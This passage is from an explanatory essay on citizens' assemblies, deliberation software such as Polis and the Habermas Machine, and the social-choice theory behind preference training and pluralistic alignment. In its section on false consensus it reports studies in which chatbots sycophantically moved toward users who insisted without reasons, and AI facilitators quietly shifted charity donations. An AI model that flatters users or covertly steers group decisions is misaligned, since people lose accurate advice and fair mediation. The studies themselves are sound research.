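- Normative: people accept that their opponents' values are legitimate, even if they give them less weight.
- Epistemic: people accept that their opponents' factual beliefs are credible, even if they don't share them.
- Preference: people agree on which options are available and how these relate to one another, for example by placing them along one line, as in the research on single-peaked preferences.

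Dryzek and Niemeyer thought this was a more reasonable aim than full consensus, which might just mean that somebody had stopped objecting.

Some of the Snohomish members seem to have reached the normative kind. By the third weekend Raithatha said he was thinking about social and equity concerns that he hadn't considered before. Hillary Moralez, who had hoped to stop the county's use of AI altogether, could now see its value for services such as translation. But these are only two people's comments to a reporter, and a before-and-after survey of all the members would be much better evidence.

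Moralez also said she now understood that stopping everything was "completely not an option". That may have been her considered judgment, or she may have resigned herself to it after seeing how many AI tools the county already had. An 80% vote can include both people who are convinced and people who are resigned.

Taiwan's assembly on fraudulent online advertisements had national reach and led to quicker action. In 2024, scammers were advertising with deepfakes of well-known people, and the government wanted to avoid top-down censorship. According to Tang, then the digital minister, it sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and chose 447 people to match the population. They talked in groups of ten, and each person had to convince the other nine before an idea could go further. An AI model then combined the proposals from all 44 groups. Tang says that 85% agreed with the resulting package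 and the other 15% could live with it. Tang also says that several parties in the legislature supported it and that impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year.

Tang ran the ministry responsible, so this isn't an independent evaluation, and the drop in advertisements shows at most that the resulting policy worked. Scams are also unusually easy to agree on, because hardly anyone outside the business defends them. The more interesting figure may be the 15% who didn't agree but accepted the result. According to Tang, Taiwan now holds assemblies for every category of AI risk, and each one involves the people harmed by that kind of system. They have good reason to take part, but they aren't a cross-section of the public.

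### Who chooses the question?

Critics of assemblies often object that the organisers decide what members hear and may discuss. The Snohomish assembly provided some evidence for this objection. Rhodes complained to KNKX that the facilitators were dismissive whenever someone raised the environmental effects of data centres. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, replied that they had to protect everyone's time and concentrate on what the county controlled. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations on their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to attach them to the report as an appendix.

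The members also never heard from the county employees who would have to follow their rules. The county executive had kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence, while Nate Nehring, a councilmember who sponsored it, had recommended sending some. Both positions are reasonable, since officials might steer an assembly towards what suits them, but without hearing from them its members may recommend something that can't work.

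Companies are more tempted to choose convenient questions. In November 2025 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 503 people in India and the United States to discuss AI agents, with Microsoft, PayPal, Oracle and other firms as partners. More companies are joining the 2026 round, according to Stanford CDDRL. The two guiding questions in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Both assume that people will use agents. They are sensible questions for designing a product, but even complete agreement on the answers wouldn't show that participants wanted companies to build more capable agents.

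Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, a deliberative poll from the month before, instead took its questions from proposals in Colorado's consumer AI act. The researchers compared 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado with control groups. The subject is less convenient for companies, but it is also somewhat removed from frontier AI, since the act covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, not generative AI.

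For an assembly on the pace of frontier AI, the choice of witnesses would be controversial. Members who heard first from Amodei might form a very different view from members who heard first from Narayanan and Kapoor. Organisers can reduce the problem by letting each camp choose some of the speakers, and by letting members call their own and add to the agenda. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) recommends that experts diagnose technical incidents while citizens judge values and how much risk is acceptable. The Statement on Superintelligence implies the same division and has the same weakness, because experts who disagree about the danger can't give an assembly a single estimate to judge.

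### What about everyone who wasn't chosen?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argued in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that giving an assembly the power to decide would require everybody else to defer to it blindly. Other citizens did not elect the members and cannot vote them out. Lafont also pointed out that an assembly is supposed to change its members' minds. The more it does so, the less their opinions resemble the public's, so even members who resembled the public at the start may not decide as the public would.

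The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* makes a related criticism. It compares assemblies to "lossy" computer files, which leave out some of the original, and argues for strengthening lasting groups in which people can organise and act together. A trade union, for instance, can still respond if a government breaks its promise after an assembly has disbanded.

Letting everyone vote, as Ireland did, was a good answer to Lafont. The assembly made a recommendation, parliament examined it, and a voter who opposed abortion then had the same vote as any former assembly member. Lafont herself saw a role for assemblies that alert the public to an issue or challenge the majority's view, as long as the public still decides.

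A referendum is much harder to arrange for the whole world. An assembly of 10,000 people drawn from all of humanity would include about one person in 800,000. Tang concedes that most people would not be invited and wants other venues, online and offline, where they could contribute. Those would give the Kenyan farmer a way to send her views to the assembly, but nobody would be required to act on them.

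### Do governments adopt the results?

The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, reviewed nearly 300 assemblies and similar processes in 2020, but could find out what happened to the recommendations in only 55. In 76% of those, the authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations, and in 11% they carried out none. Authorities are probably keener to publicise recommendations they followed, so the rate across all the processes may well be lower.

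The share of proposals adopted also depends on what counts as adoption. The 150 members of France's climate convention met for seven weekends in 2019 and 2020 and made 149 proposals, which President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an article in favour of assemblies, says that more than 60% are now in force as policy. In March 2021, the French environmental news site Reporterre counted only about 10% as taken up by the government. Later laws may explain some of the gap, and presumably the government adopted some proposals in a weaker form. The members themselves graded the government's response 3.3 out of 10 that year.

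Adoption rates can also mislead because they count every proposal equally. A government that accepted nine minor proposals and rejected the one major proposal would score 90%. Members of an assembly on AI might care far more about a limit on training runs than about a dozen recommendations on school lessons and labels.

Paris tries to prevent this kind of filtering by having members of its permanent assembly write the legal text with the city. Claudia Chwalisz describes the method in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. The city council passed the first bill written this way, on homelessness, in July 2024. In Snohomish, the council promised only to consider the 35 recommendations, and some participants told KNKX they worried the council might not take them seriously. Still, the two councilmembers who sponsored the assembly have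 a political reason to make sure it produces results.

### A world assembly on the pace of AI

Landemore and Tang see a race between companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. American companies and officials use the race with China to argue against binding rules at home, so ending it would remove their best excuse. In their view, both races are stag hunts, in which everyone does best by cooperating but anyone who cooperates alone loses out, so the rivals need assurance that others will cooperate more than they need compulsion.

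For assurance, somebody has to verify that each laboratory is keeping to the agreed pace, and a witness whom all sides trust has to vouch for it. Evaluators with employee-like access could do the verification, but those hired by a company can't vouch for the company, because its rivals wouldn't trust them. Landemore and Tang therefore want an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the laboratories and national governments.

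The proposal fills a real gap, because the American and Chinese governments could each see a report from the other's evaluators as propaganda. But people chosen by lot can't inspect a data centre. At most they can question the inspectors, compare their accounts and judge whether the evidence is good enough. A member from Brazil or Kenya may have no reason to favour either side, which would make her judgment useful, but she would still rely on inspectors whom the two governments don't trust. An assembly is better equipped to say what pace and risk people would accept than to confirm that a rival has complied. Even if it could confirm this perfectly, that would help only if both governments preferred a shared slowdown to winning alone.

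Landemore, Sorota and Tang had already argued for choosing citizens at random in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). In August 2026, a month before the proposal with Tang, Landemore wrote in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a full global process might take more time than the world has. Landemore suggested starting with a consultation through the big companies' chatbots, which could produce a draft within months. Online discussions among people would follow, then local and national assemblies feeding into a global one, which could approve, amend or replace the earlier drafts. The UN would be the natural convener. The result would bind governments only as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does, which no court enforces but which makes violations more damaging to a state's reputation.

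The quick version lacks some of what the September plan needs. Landemore admits that a text produced by companies' models from an unrepresentative set of users would have limited legitimacy. The laboratories would also control the text at the start, although the witness is supposed to be independent of them. The slow version may take too long. Ireland needed 18 months to get from the assembly's first working weekend on abortion to the referendum, while Amodei, warning about a swarm of agents, gave the world 6 to 12 months. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* offers a partial solution, which is to convene an assembly before an emergency to set the limits within which officials may then act quickly.

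Some of the groundwork for citizens' assemblies on AI exists. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a standing global assembly whose first subject was climate change. That assembly now supports the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make community assemblies and global deliberation part of international AI governance. The campaign launched a white paper around the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, submitted recommendations for the next Dialogue, and spent September designing a toolkit that communities could use to hold their own assemblies. Connected by Data, the British group that acts as the campaign's interim secretariat, had been collecting assembly designs for some time. One option in its *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) was an expert body that would pay existing assemblies to take up AI, so that a standing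 climate assembly might consider AI's environmental effects. None of this gives an assembly power over the pace of frontier development, which would require the consent of the governments that are racing.

Those governments would look closely at the membership. If seats were proportional to population, an assembly of 1,000 would have about 170 members from China and about 40 from the United States. Washington would probably object to that, and Beijing would object to equal numbers. The Chinese members would also go home to a government that punishes some kinds of dissent, so American officials would have a reason to discount what they said even if they spoke freely.

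## Can AI help people find common ground?

A world assembly of 10,000 people would leave out nearly everyone, because people can only discuss things properly in small groups. Software can process thousands of contributions at once, so several research teams have tried using it for part of an assembly's work. Some tools look for agreement among people, while the newest argue on people's behalf.

### Polis

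Polis is open-source software for large online discussions. An organiser chooses a subject, and participants vote agree, disagree or pass on short statements about it. They can add statements for others to vote on, but they can't reply to anyone, so they have little opportunity to quarrel.

The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Most cells are empty because few people vote on everything. The software reduces the table to a map that places people who voted alike close together, then sorts nearby people into groups. It then identifies statements that people in every group are likely to approve. The developers call this "group informed consensus" (*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*, 2025).

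Suppose 80 voters fall into one group and 20 into another. The statement "Companies should decide for themselves when to release a model" is approved by 95% of the large group and 10% of the small one. "Companies should report serious accidents within a week" is approved by 75% of each. The first statement gets more votes, 78 to 75. But if each statement is scored by multiplying the two groups' approval rates, the first gets about 0.10 and the second about 0.56. Under this scoring, a statement needs support from both groups to do well, so participants have a reason to write statements that the other group could accept.

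The best-known user of Polis is vTaiwan, a consultation process that civic volunteers built with Taiwan's government. In 2015 it used Polis to discuss whether to legalise Uber. According to *Sorting a Public?*, users, moderators and the algorithm all helped to shape that debate. vTaiwan later used Polis to discuss AI regulation. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that the online votes revealed five opinion groups, and that the organisers then built a workshop around the statements that divided them. This division of work seems sensible, because the software finds the easy agreements with little effort and people can spend their time on the rest. The makers of Polis, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, wrote in *Polis* (2021) that the software had directly affected legislation.

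A statement can win broad support only if somebody thinks of it and enough people see it. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, calls the changing set of statements essential to the design. But someone who votes only on the first day has no recorded view on statements added later. Participants also usually choose themselves, as in Britain's debate on GM crops, so the map may not resemble the public.

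### The Habermas Machine

Polis finds agreement on sentences that participants have already written. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built, writes new ones. Its name comes from Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. It works like a mediator who meets each party separately:

1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
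2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from those opinions.
3. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the best drafts.
5. The participants rank these drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
6. The models use the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the participants rank those too.

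The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares drafts in pairs and picks a winner even when majorities form a cycle. Near-copies of a draft don't split its vote, which helps when a model can generate dozens of similar sentences. Arrow's theorem still applies, and this rule gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives, so adding or removing a losing draft can change the winner.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence, from experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one experiment, each of 75 groups had a human mediator, who was offered a bonus each time the group liked their statement best. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%. The human mediators had some training but weren't professionals, so this doesn't show that the AI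 would beat an experienced mediator. The AI was also faster, taking seconds rather than minutes.

People's own views also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The gap grew by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average effect is roughly one person changing sides for every five groups. That is modest, but there was no change when people only read and rated one another's opinions. Groups seemed to converge in a similar way when the human mediator's statement won, so the effect may be due more to private mediation than to AI.

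The statements represented minority views fairly well. Minorities made up an average of 29% of the participants in divided groups, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. But people still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Most participants came from an online recruitment service. The team also held a virtual assembly of 200 people chosen to match the UK population. They discussed nine subjects over three one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly heard no expert witnesses, so participants could have agreed on something false without anyone pointing it out.

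A later experiment was less encouraging. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, asked groups of three to discuss for five minutes how to divide money among charities, with $7,200 in real donations at stake in total. Each of the 879 participants took part in three rounds and had an AI facilitator in the chat for at least two of them. The facilitator didn't significantly increase agreement, perhaps because the groups already agreed so much (a typical agreement score after the first discussion was 91 out of 100). Participants still preferred having it, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, though the balance of who spoke hadn't improved.

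The facilitators also changed where the money went. One charity, the Global Fund for Women, received 5.5 percentage points less with one type of facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with another. Parisi and colleagues weren't looking for this effect in advance, so it needs another test. They suspect the facilitators gave unusual proposals extra weight by repeating them in summaries. If the effect is real, it is worrying, because nobody had told the facilitators to favour any charity and the participants would have had no way to notice.

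### Several statements instead of one

A single statement may be the wrong goal for a deeply divided group. Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues proposed an alternative called generative social choice, in which a model writes a short list of statements that represents people in proportion to their numbers.

Suppose a list of five statements is meant to represent 100 people, with each statement representing 20. The system looks for the statement that some group of 20 would endorse most strongly, adds it to the list and sets those 20 people aside. It then repeats the process with the remaining 80, and so on. If 40 people want to race ahead with AI, 35 want to regulate it and 25 want a pause, the first group might get two statements and the other two groups one each. The fifth statement would have to suit the remaining 15 people who want regulation and 5 who want a pause.

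If predictions of what people would endorse were perfect, this procedure would be mathematically guaranteed to represent every sufficiently large and united group. In practice, the predictions come from a language model and can be wrong. In a trial about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 people said that a list of five statements represented them mostly or perfectly. The procedure is a good way to show a parliament what the public thinks, including where people disagree. The parliament would still need a vote or a bargain to choose between a race and a pause.

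### Agents that deliberate for people

All these methods need people to write, read and vote. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested a way to avoid most of that work. An AI agent interviews a person about a policy question and then argues on that person's behalf in a discussion with other people's agents. After each round, a separate "Policy Writer" agent revises a draft policy. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, hoped this could give people a say in many more decisions than they have time for, including technical ones.

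The team first ran 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents. They also simulated the people, using invented life stories that matched US demographics. The agents suggested some interesting ideas, such as whistleblower protection for an AI agent that reports another agent's behaviour. But every discussion ended at the earliest possible round, because the agents already agreed.

A written policy can usually satisfy one more person by adding a sentence, so nobody has to lose. This was a problem for an experiment about disagreement, so the researchers switched to a fixed budget, where any increase for one priority had to come from another. For a topic such as privacy, the agents had to divide 100% of the money among four priorities: consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data.

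The researchers then ran 6,000 simulated budget discussions and dropped 53 in which a model refused to discuss biological research, leaving 5,947. They measured a person's influence by how closely the final budget matched the one that person wanted. For example, if someone wanted a 40-30-20-10 split and the group settled on 25 for each priority, 20 of the 100 points would go to different priorities than that person wanted, so the match would be 80%.

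Agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Stating preferences in numbers also helped, though exaggerated numbers helped less than honest ones. Agents that spoke later did better, and agents running on Claude Opus 5 did better than those running on four other models. Whether an agent used logical arguments or personal stories made no significant difference.

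These results suggest that delegation could turn into a contest. Anyone who learns that stubborn, long-winded agents do better has a reason to ask for one, and if everybody does, the advantage mostly disappears and the discussions get worse. Organisers could cap message length and randomise the speaking order, but it would be harder to stop a wealthy participant from using a better model.

In the last experiment, 746 Americans each tried three processes, in random order and on different AI safety topics.

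| Process | What the person did | Average satisfaction, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Argued in a group with four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
| Agents | Gave an interview, after which an agent argued for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview, after which one model wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

Most participants preferred to take part themselves. The study's main claim in favour of agents is that they closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The remaining difference in fairness was small enough to be due to chance. But the 68% comes from the most favourable of three satisfaction measures. Based on the effect sizes Anthis and colleagues report, the figure is about 58% when people compared the three processes at the end, and about 40% for ratings they gave during the discussions.

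Another limitation is that people in the "direct discussion" talked with four AI participants rather than with other humans. When asked to compare agents with a discussion among humans, people split evenly. Some found it difficult to keep up with the AI participants, which may have lowered the rating for direct discussion. So the study gives a fair idea of how people feel about being represented by an agent, but little evidence of how agents compare with a citizens' assembly.

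People mostly thought their agents had represented them accurately, though one complained that the agent "was steamrolled". Differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of the preference for direct discussion. Perhaps people value speaking for themselves even when someone else could make their points just as well.

Agents also need supervision, which people may not provide. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) ran a public website where agents joined discussions on behalf of their users, who could correct anything the agent had said. Only 8 of 91 users ever corrected an opinion. The others may have been satisfied, but the opinions that agents wrote without a fresh interview were suspiciously similar. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opened with the same four words.

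### When the agreement is false

An AI system can produce false consensus by leaving out disagreement that real people would have had, or by finding words that hide it.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) found strong evidence of the first. It covered 1,980 runs with groups of five AI agents, on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed. In two thirds of the runs the agents held a discussion, and in the rest they only answered the same survey twice. Their discussions were about as respectful and well argued as human ones, but the agents started with only about a third of the diversity of opinion in the human assemblies.

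Flechtner also measured meta-consensus, which is whether people who agree about the arguments agree about the policies to the same degree. Human assemblies improved by about 0.10 on average, while AI groups improved by about 0.03, even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate. The AI groups did best on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and got worse on Swiss health care and on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala, where values mattered more. Giving the agents personalities based on real survey answers made them more diverse than the humans but didn't improve their reasoning as a group.

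The models in that study date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. The result is also much stronger evidence against replacing people with agents than against using a machine to mediate between them, as the Habermas Machine does, because that machine gets its diversity from its human participants. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) provides further evidence against replacing people with agents, since its AI groups agreed more than the human groups they stood in for.

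Flattery makes this worse. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) tested what happens when a user states a contested opinion and then insists on it without giving a new reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user in 73% of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o in 81% of 100. The test was small and used older models and prompts designed to pressure them. Still, if Ruth and Tomas each consulted an assistant like that, both could come away thinking that any sensible person would agree with them. An AI mediator with the same tendency might give way to whoever complained most.

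The second kind of false consensus comes from vague wording. Ruth and Tomas could both endorse "Society should develop AI responsibly", but they would disagree about what to do with a model that failed its safety test. Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that using the Habermas Machine with very large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They suggest working in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, each table would agree on a statement, and the machine would then look for agreement among ten tables at a time. People could check the result at every stage, though specific proposals could also be lost at each one.

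Low and colleagues found some evidence of this trade-off on their website. They asked two AI judges to rate statements from ten discussions on how easily a government could act on them. The statements that won the agents' vote scored 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5, while statements from a model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. One judge rated the specific statements much lower on how well they represented the participants, but the other's ratings differed only slightly. Specific statements may therefore represent participants better than the first judge's ratings suggest.

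*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a vague term can hold a coalition together, and that a model may split the coalition by fixing the term's meaning. The supporters of the Statement on Superintelligence agree on the word "safely" partly because nobody has defined it. An undefined word is enough for a campaign, but a regulator who must approve or refuse a particular model needs a definition. A mediator's statement should therefore be specific enough for the next decision that depends on it.

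Critics of the Habermas Machine complain more broadly that it measures the wrong thing. Flechtner argues that you can't tell from a statement's high ranking whether people reasoned their way to common ground or the model found wording that nobody minded. Participants' own views also changed, which partly answers this, since clever wording alone wouldn't obviously change them. But they might have changed their minds because they learned from the statement where the group stood. Giving people a fixed budget, or asking them a follow-up question about a hard case, would be a better test than asking whether they like the statement.

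### Who controls the mediator?

These risks matter more when the subject is AI. Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine and employs most of the researchers behind the agents study. Google also sells AI and would have to obey any limits that a public process recommended. This doesn't show that either study was biased, and both include results unfavorable to their own methods. But a company that ran a real process of this kind could influence it through the choice of question, training data, voting rule or model, and most participants would see only the final statement.

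Landemore's plan to start a global consultation through the big companies' chatbots would have this problem. If a facilitator can move 5.5% of a charity budget without anyone intending it, one with a commercial interest might move the recommended pace of AI development. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviews ten projects that OpenAI funded to gather public input on AI. It finds that the projects shared several unspoken assumptions, and suggests that better forms of participation might come from outside the industry. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) also objects to treating AI as the remedy for the problems of democratic debate.

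AI facilitation may also keep away people who distrust AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI was going to facilitate it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. This might do little harm in a discussion of housing, but a discussion of whether to slow AI down would lose many of the people on one side, who would then have a good reason to reject the result.

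Some safeguards are fairly easy to put in place. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants how the machine expects them to vote, so that they can correct it. An independent body could choose the question and publish the opinions, drafts and rankings, with names removed. It could also give the same opinions to American and Chinese models and compare the statements they write, which might reassure two governments that would never trust each other's mediator. This check would catch a bias that one company had put in, but could miss one that all the models share. In Flechtner's experiments, groups that mixed models from different developers were only slightly more diverse than groups that didn't. Polis is easier to check, because anyone with the votes and the code can recompute the groups, but people have to write the compromise themselves.

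## Can one AI system serve people who disagree?

People can reject a statement that an AI mediator drafts for them. They have less control over the chatbot that answers their everyday questions, because most AI users share a handful of models. Each model needs some way to respond when its users disagree, and its developers usually choose that way.

### How training turns judgments into votes

Preference training usually has three steps. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers in a way that predicts those choices. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

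The standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the share of people who prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, *r*:

share preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of 1 predicts that 73% of people prefer the higher-scoring answer. The formula treats people as if they had the same preferences and sometimes made mistakes. If their preferences differ, fitting the scores acts as a voting rule that settles the disagreement.

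Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) identify the rule in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Suppose 100 people judge three answers. Sixty rank them A-B-C, and forty rank them B-C-A.

| Answer | Borda points (2, 1, 0) | Average share of comparisons won | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 60% | 2 |
| B | 140 | 70% | 1 |
| C | 40 | 20% | 0 |

When the scores fit the data as well as possible, each answer's predicted average share of wins equals its actual average share. The scores therefore rank the answers in the same order as a Borda count, so B comes first even though a majority puts A first. If people compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores imply that only about 42% prefer A to B, when 60% actually do.

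B is a defensible winner because everyone ranks it first or second, while forty people rank A last. A Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable, which its critics say rewards blandness. But hardly anyone chose this rule on purpose. Many developers first reduce the data to the majority's choice for each pair, discarding the size of the majority. This changes the rule to one that counts how many pairs each answer wins, and A wins. A seemingly routine data-cleaning step can therefore decide whose favourite answer the chatbot gives.

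The last step of training can exaggerate the result. In an idealised version, it multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(β*r), where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard the developers push towards high scores. B's score is only about 0.3 higher than A's, but if the two answers were equally likely at first and β is 10, B becomes about 21 times as likely as A. The majority will then hardly ever see A, its favourite.

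### What the theory has found

The Borda result assumes plenty of data and a separate score for every answer. Real training has further problems, one of which is that language models produce many versions of the same answer. Suppose the developers add three paraphrases of B to the example, and people are evenly split between the versions. Each version of B now wins 58% of its comparisons on average, while A still wins 60%, so A comes first even though nobody has changed their mind. Developers can reduce the effect by giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but they have to decide what counts as close.

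A reward model can even go against a unanimous preference. It scores answers by their features so that it can score answers nobody has rated, and one set of weights has to fit every comparison. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that the best overall fit can rank one answer below another even when everybody prefers the first.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. If people split evenly between two answers, they might all be nearly indifferent, or half might love the answer that the other half hates. One comparison per person can't distinguish these cases, but two can be enough under fairly mild assumptions about how people's tastes vary.

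Theorists measure the possible loss with distortion, the worst-case ratio of the average satisfaction people could have had to the average a method gives them. A distortion of 3 means that, in the worst case, they could have been three times as satisfied. Paul Gölz and colleagues relate distortion to η, a measure of how reliably people choose the answer they like better. They show that the distortion of standard preference training grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². More reliable choices make the worst case worse because someone who always picks her favourite gives the same response whether she prefers it slightly or enormously, so her choices reveal less about how strongly she feels.

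No method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion much below η/2 when η is large. A maximal lottery achieves this limit. It picks an answer at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other answer or mixture of answers would beat it on average. In the A-B-C example, it always picks A, which beats both rivals. In the earlier cycle, it would pick racing 50% of the time, pausing 30% and regulating 20%. Choosing at random may be tolerable for a chatbot that answers the same question many times, but it is a strange way to make a single decision about the pace of AI.

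People can also manipulate training. If A's sixty supporters falsely ranked B last, B would fall to 80 points and A would win. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but campaigners would have a reason if a company opened its training to the public. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that two methods give nobody a reason to lie if people differ only in how they weigh a shared set of features. One is to hold a separate vote on each question the system will face, without counting how strongly people feel. The other is to follow the preferences of one participant chosen at random.

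Both methods have familiar drawbacks. Separate votes could leave the system with inconsistent views, and a randomly chosen participant may hold views that nearly everyone else rejects. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to maximise total benefit while limiting the harm to any person or group, but someone still has to set that limit.

### Three kinds of pluralistic alignment

Looking for a single best answer may be a mistake. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn that a model trained to please people on average may suit nobody. They point out that developers often remove examples that raters disagree on, which teaches the model to imitate a consensus that doesn't exist.

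Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to serve or represent people whose values conflict. Researchers distinguish three forms of it, called Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism.

An Overton system shows the range of reasonable views. If asked whether governments should pause AI, it would set out the cases for racing, regulating and pausing. This respects more users' views than one bland verdict would, but the answers are longer and less decisive. Somebody also has to decide which views are reasonable, and critics of Rawls have shown how much depends on the definition of "reasonable".

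A steerable system adapts to the user, so a religious believer and an atheist could each get advice that fits their outlook. Developers can't afford to train a separate model for every person, but they can estimate someone's tastes from a few choices and adjust a shared model. Halpern and colleagues note that this personalization could narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. Steering must also have limits, because a system that adapted to every user would help someone who wanted a bomb.

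A distributional system matches the spread of opinion in a population. If 64% of people think AI is moving too fast, the system would express that view in about 64% of its answers to the question. This is useful for predicting survey results, and minority views still appear over many conversations. But each user gets one view by chance and may not know that others got a different one. The method also reproduces the population's mistakes. If a fifth of people believed a false rumour about a vaccine, a fifth of users would hear it from the chatbot.

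All three work best when people can receive different answers without affecting one another. They can't settle a choice that has one result for everybody. Wojtowicz and colleagues studied several decisions, including how to allocate donated kidneys. A system could explain several views of fairness to the patients, or agree with each patient in turn, but only one of them would get the kidney. Choosing the rule at random would produce a decision, but the losing patients could fairly ask who had approved the draw. Similarly, a chatbot can give Ruth and Tomas different opinions about superintelligence, but they will both live in the same world, whether or not superintelligence exists in it.

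Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that even a system perfectly aligned with its owner can cause harm if the owner's goals conflict with other people's. For example, a recommendation system may serve its company well by keeping people scrolling. They also object to relying on preferences, which show what people chose but not why, so an addiction can look like a value. They want systems that represent people's reasons, but concede that this approach is still mostly theoretical.

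### What companies have asked the public

Companies can also ask people directly what rules an AI should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried this in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic already trained its model Claude to judge its own answers against a list of principles, which it called a constitution. In the experiment, about 1,000 Americans used Polis to propose principles and vote on them, contributing 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes.

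The researchers built a constitution from statements with broad support across the opinion groups and trained a small model on it. This public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half, but put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The model did about as well as a comparison model on tests of language and mathematics, and showed less social bias. But the researchers left out statements that divided the groups, such as those about whether an AI should put individual liberty or the common good first, so the public constitution gave no guidance on some of the questions where handling disagreement fairly mattered most.

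The experiment had a small effect on Claude. The model it produced remained a research project, but in 2024 Anthropic added a principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design democratic ways of setting rules for AI, but said at the outset that the experiments weren't meant to bind its decisions. One of the teams developed generative social choice. In early 2025, OpenAI described pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules.

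That August, a larger exercise, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), compared public opinion with the company's Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to every request, and explained their rankings. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers by following the Spec.

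People agreed with the AI's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models used these disagreements to propose changes, and OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

The 80% is weaker evidence of public support than it sounds. OpenAI had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so its rankings may have matched people's partly for that reason. Participants had to be able to read English, and OpenAI chose the requests. Participants also judged each answer without weighing wider effects. Someone might approve of one persuasive political message without considering what millions of them would do to an election. OpenAI acknowledged these problems, and also that it never asked participants whether the final proposals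 matched what they meant.

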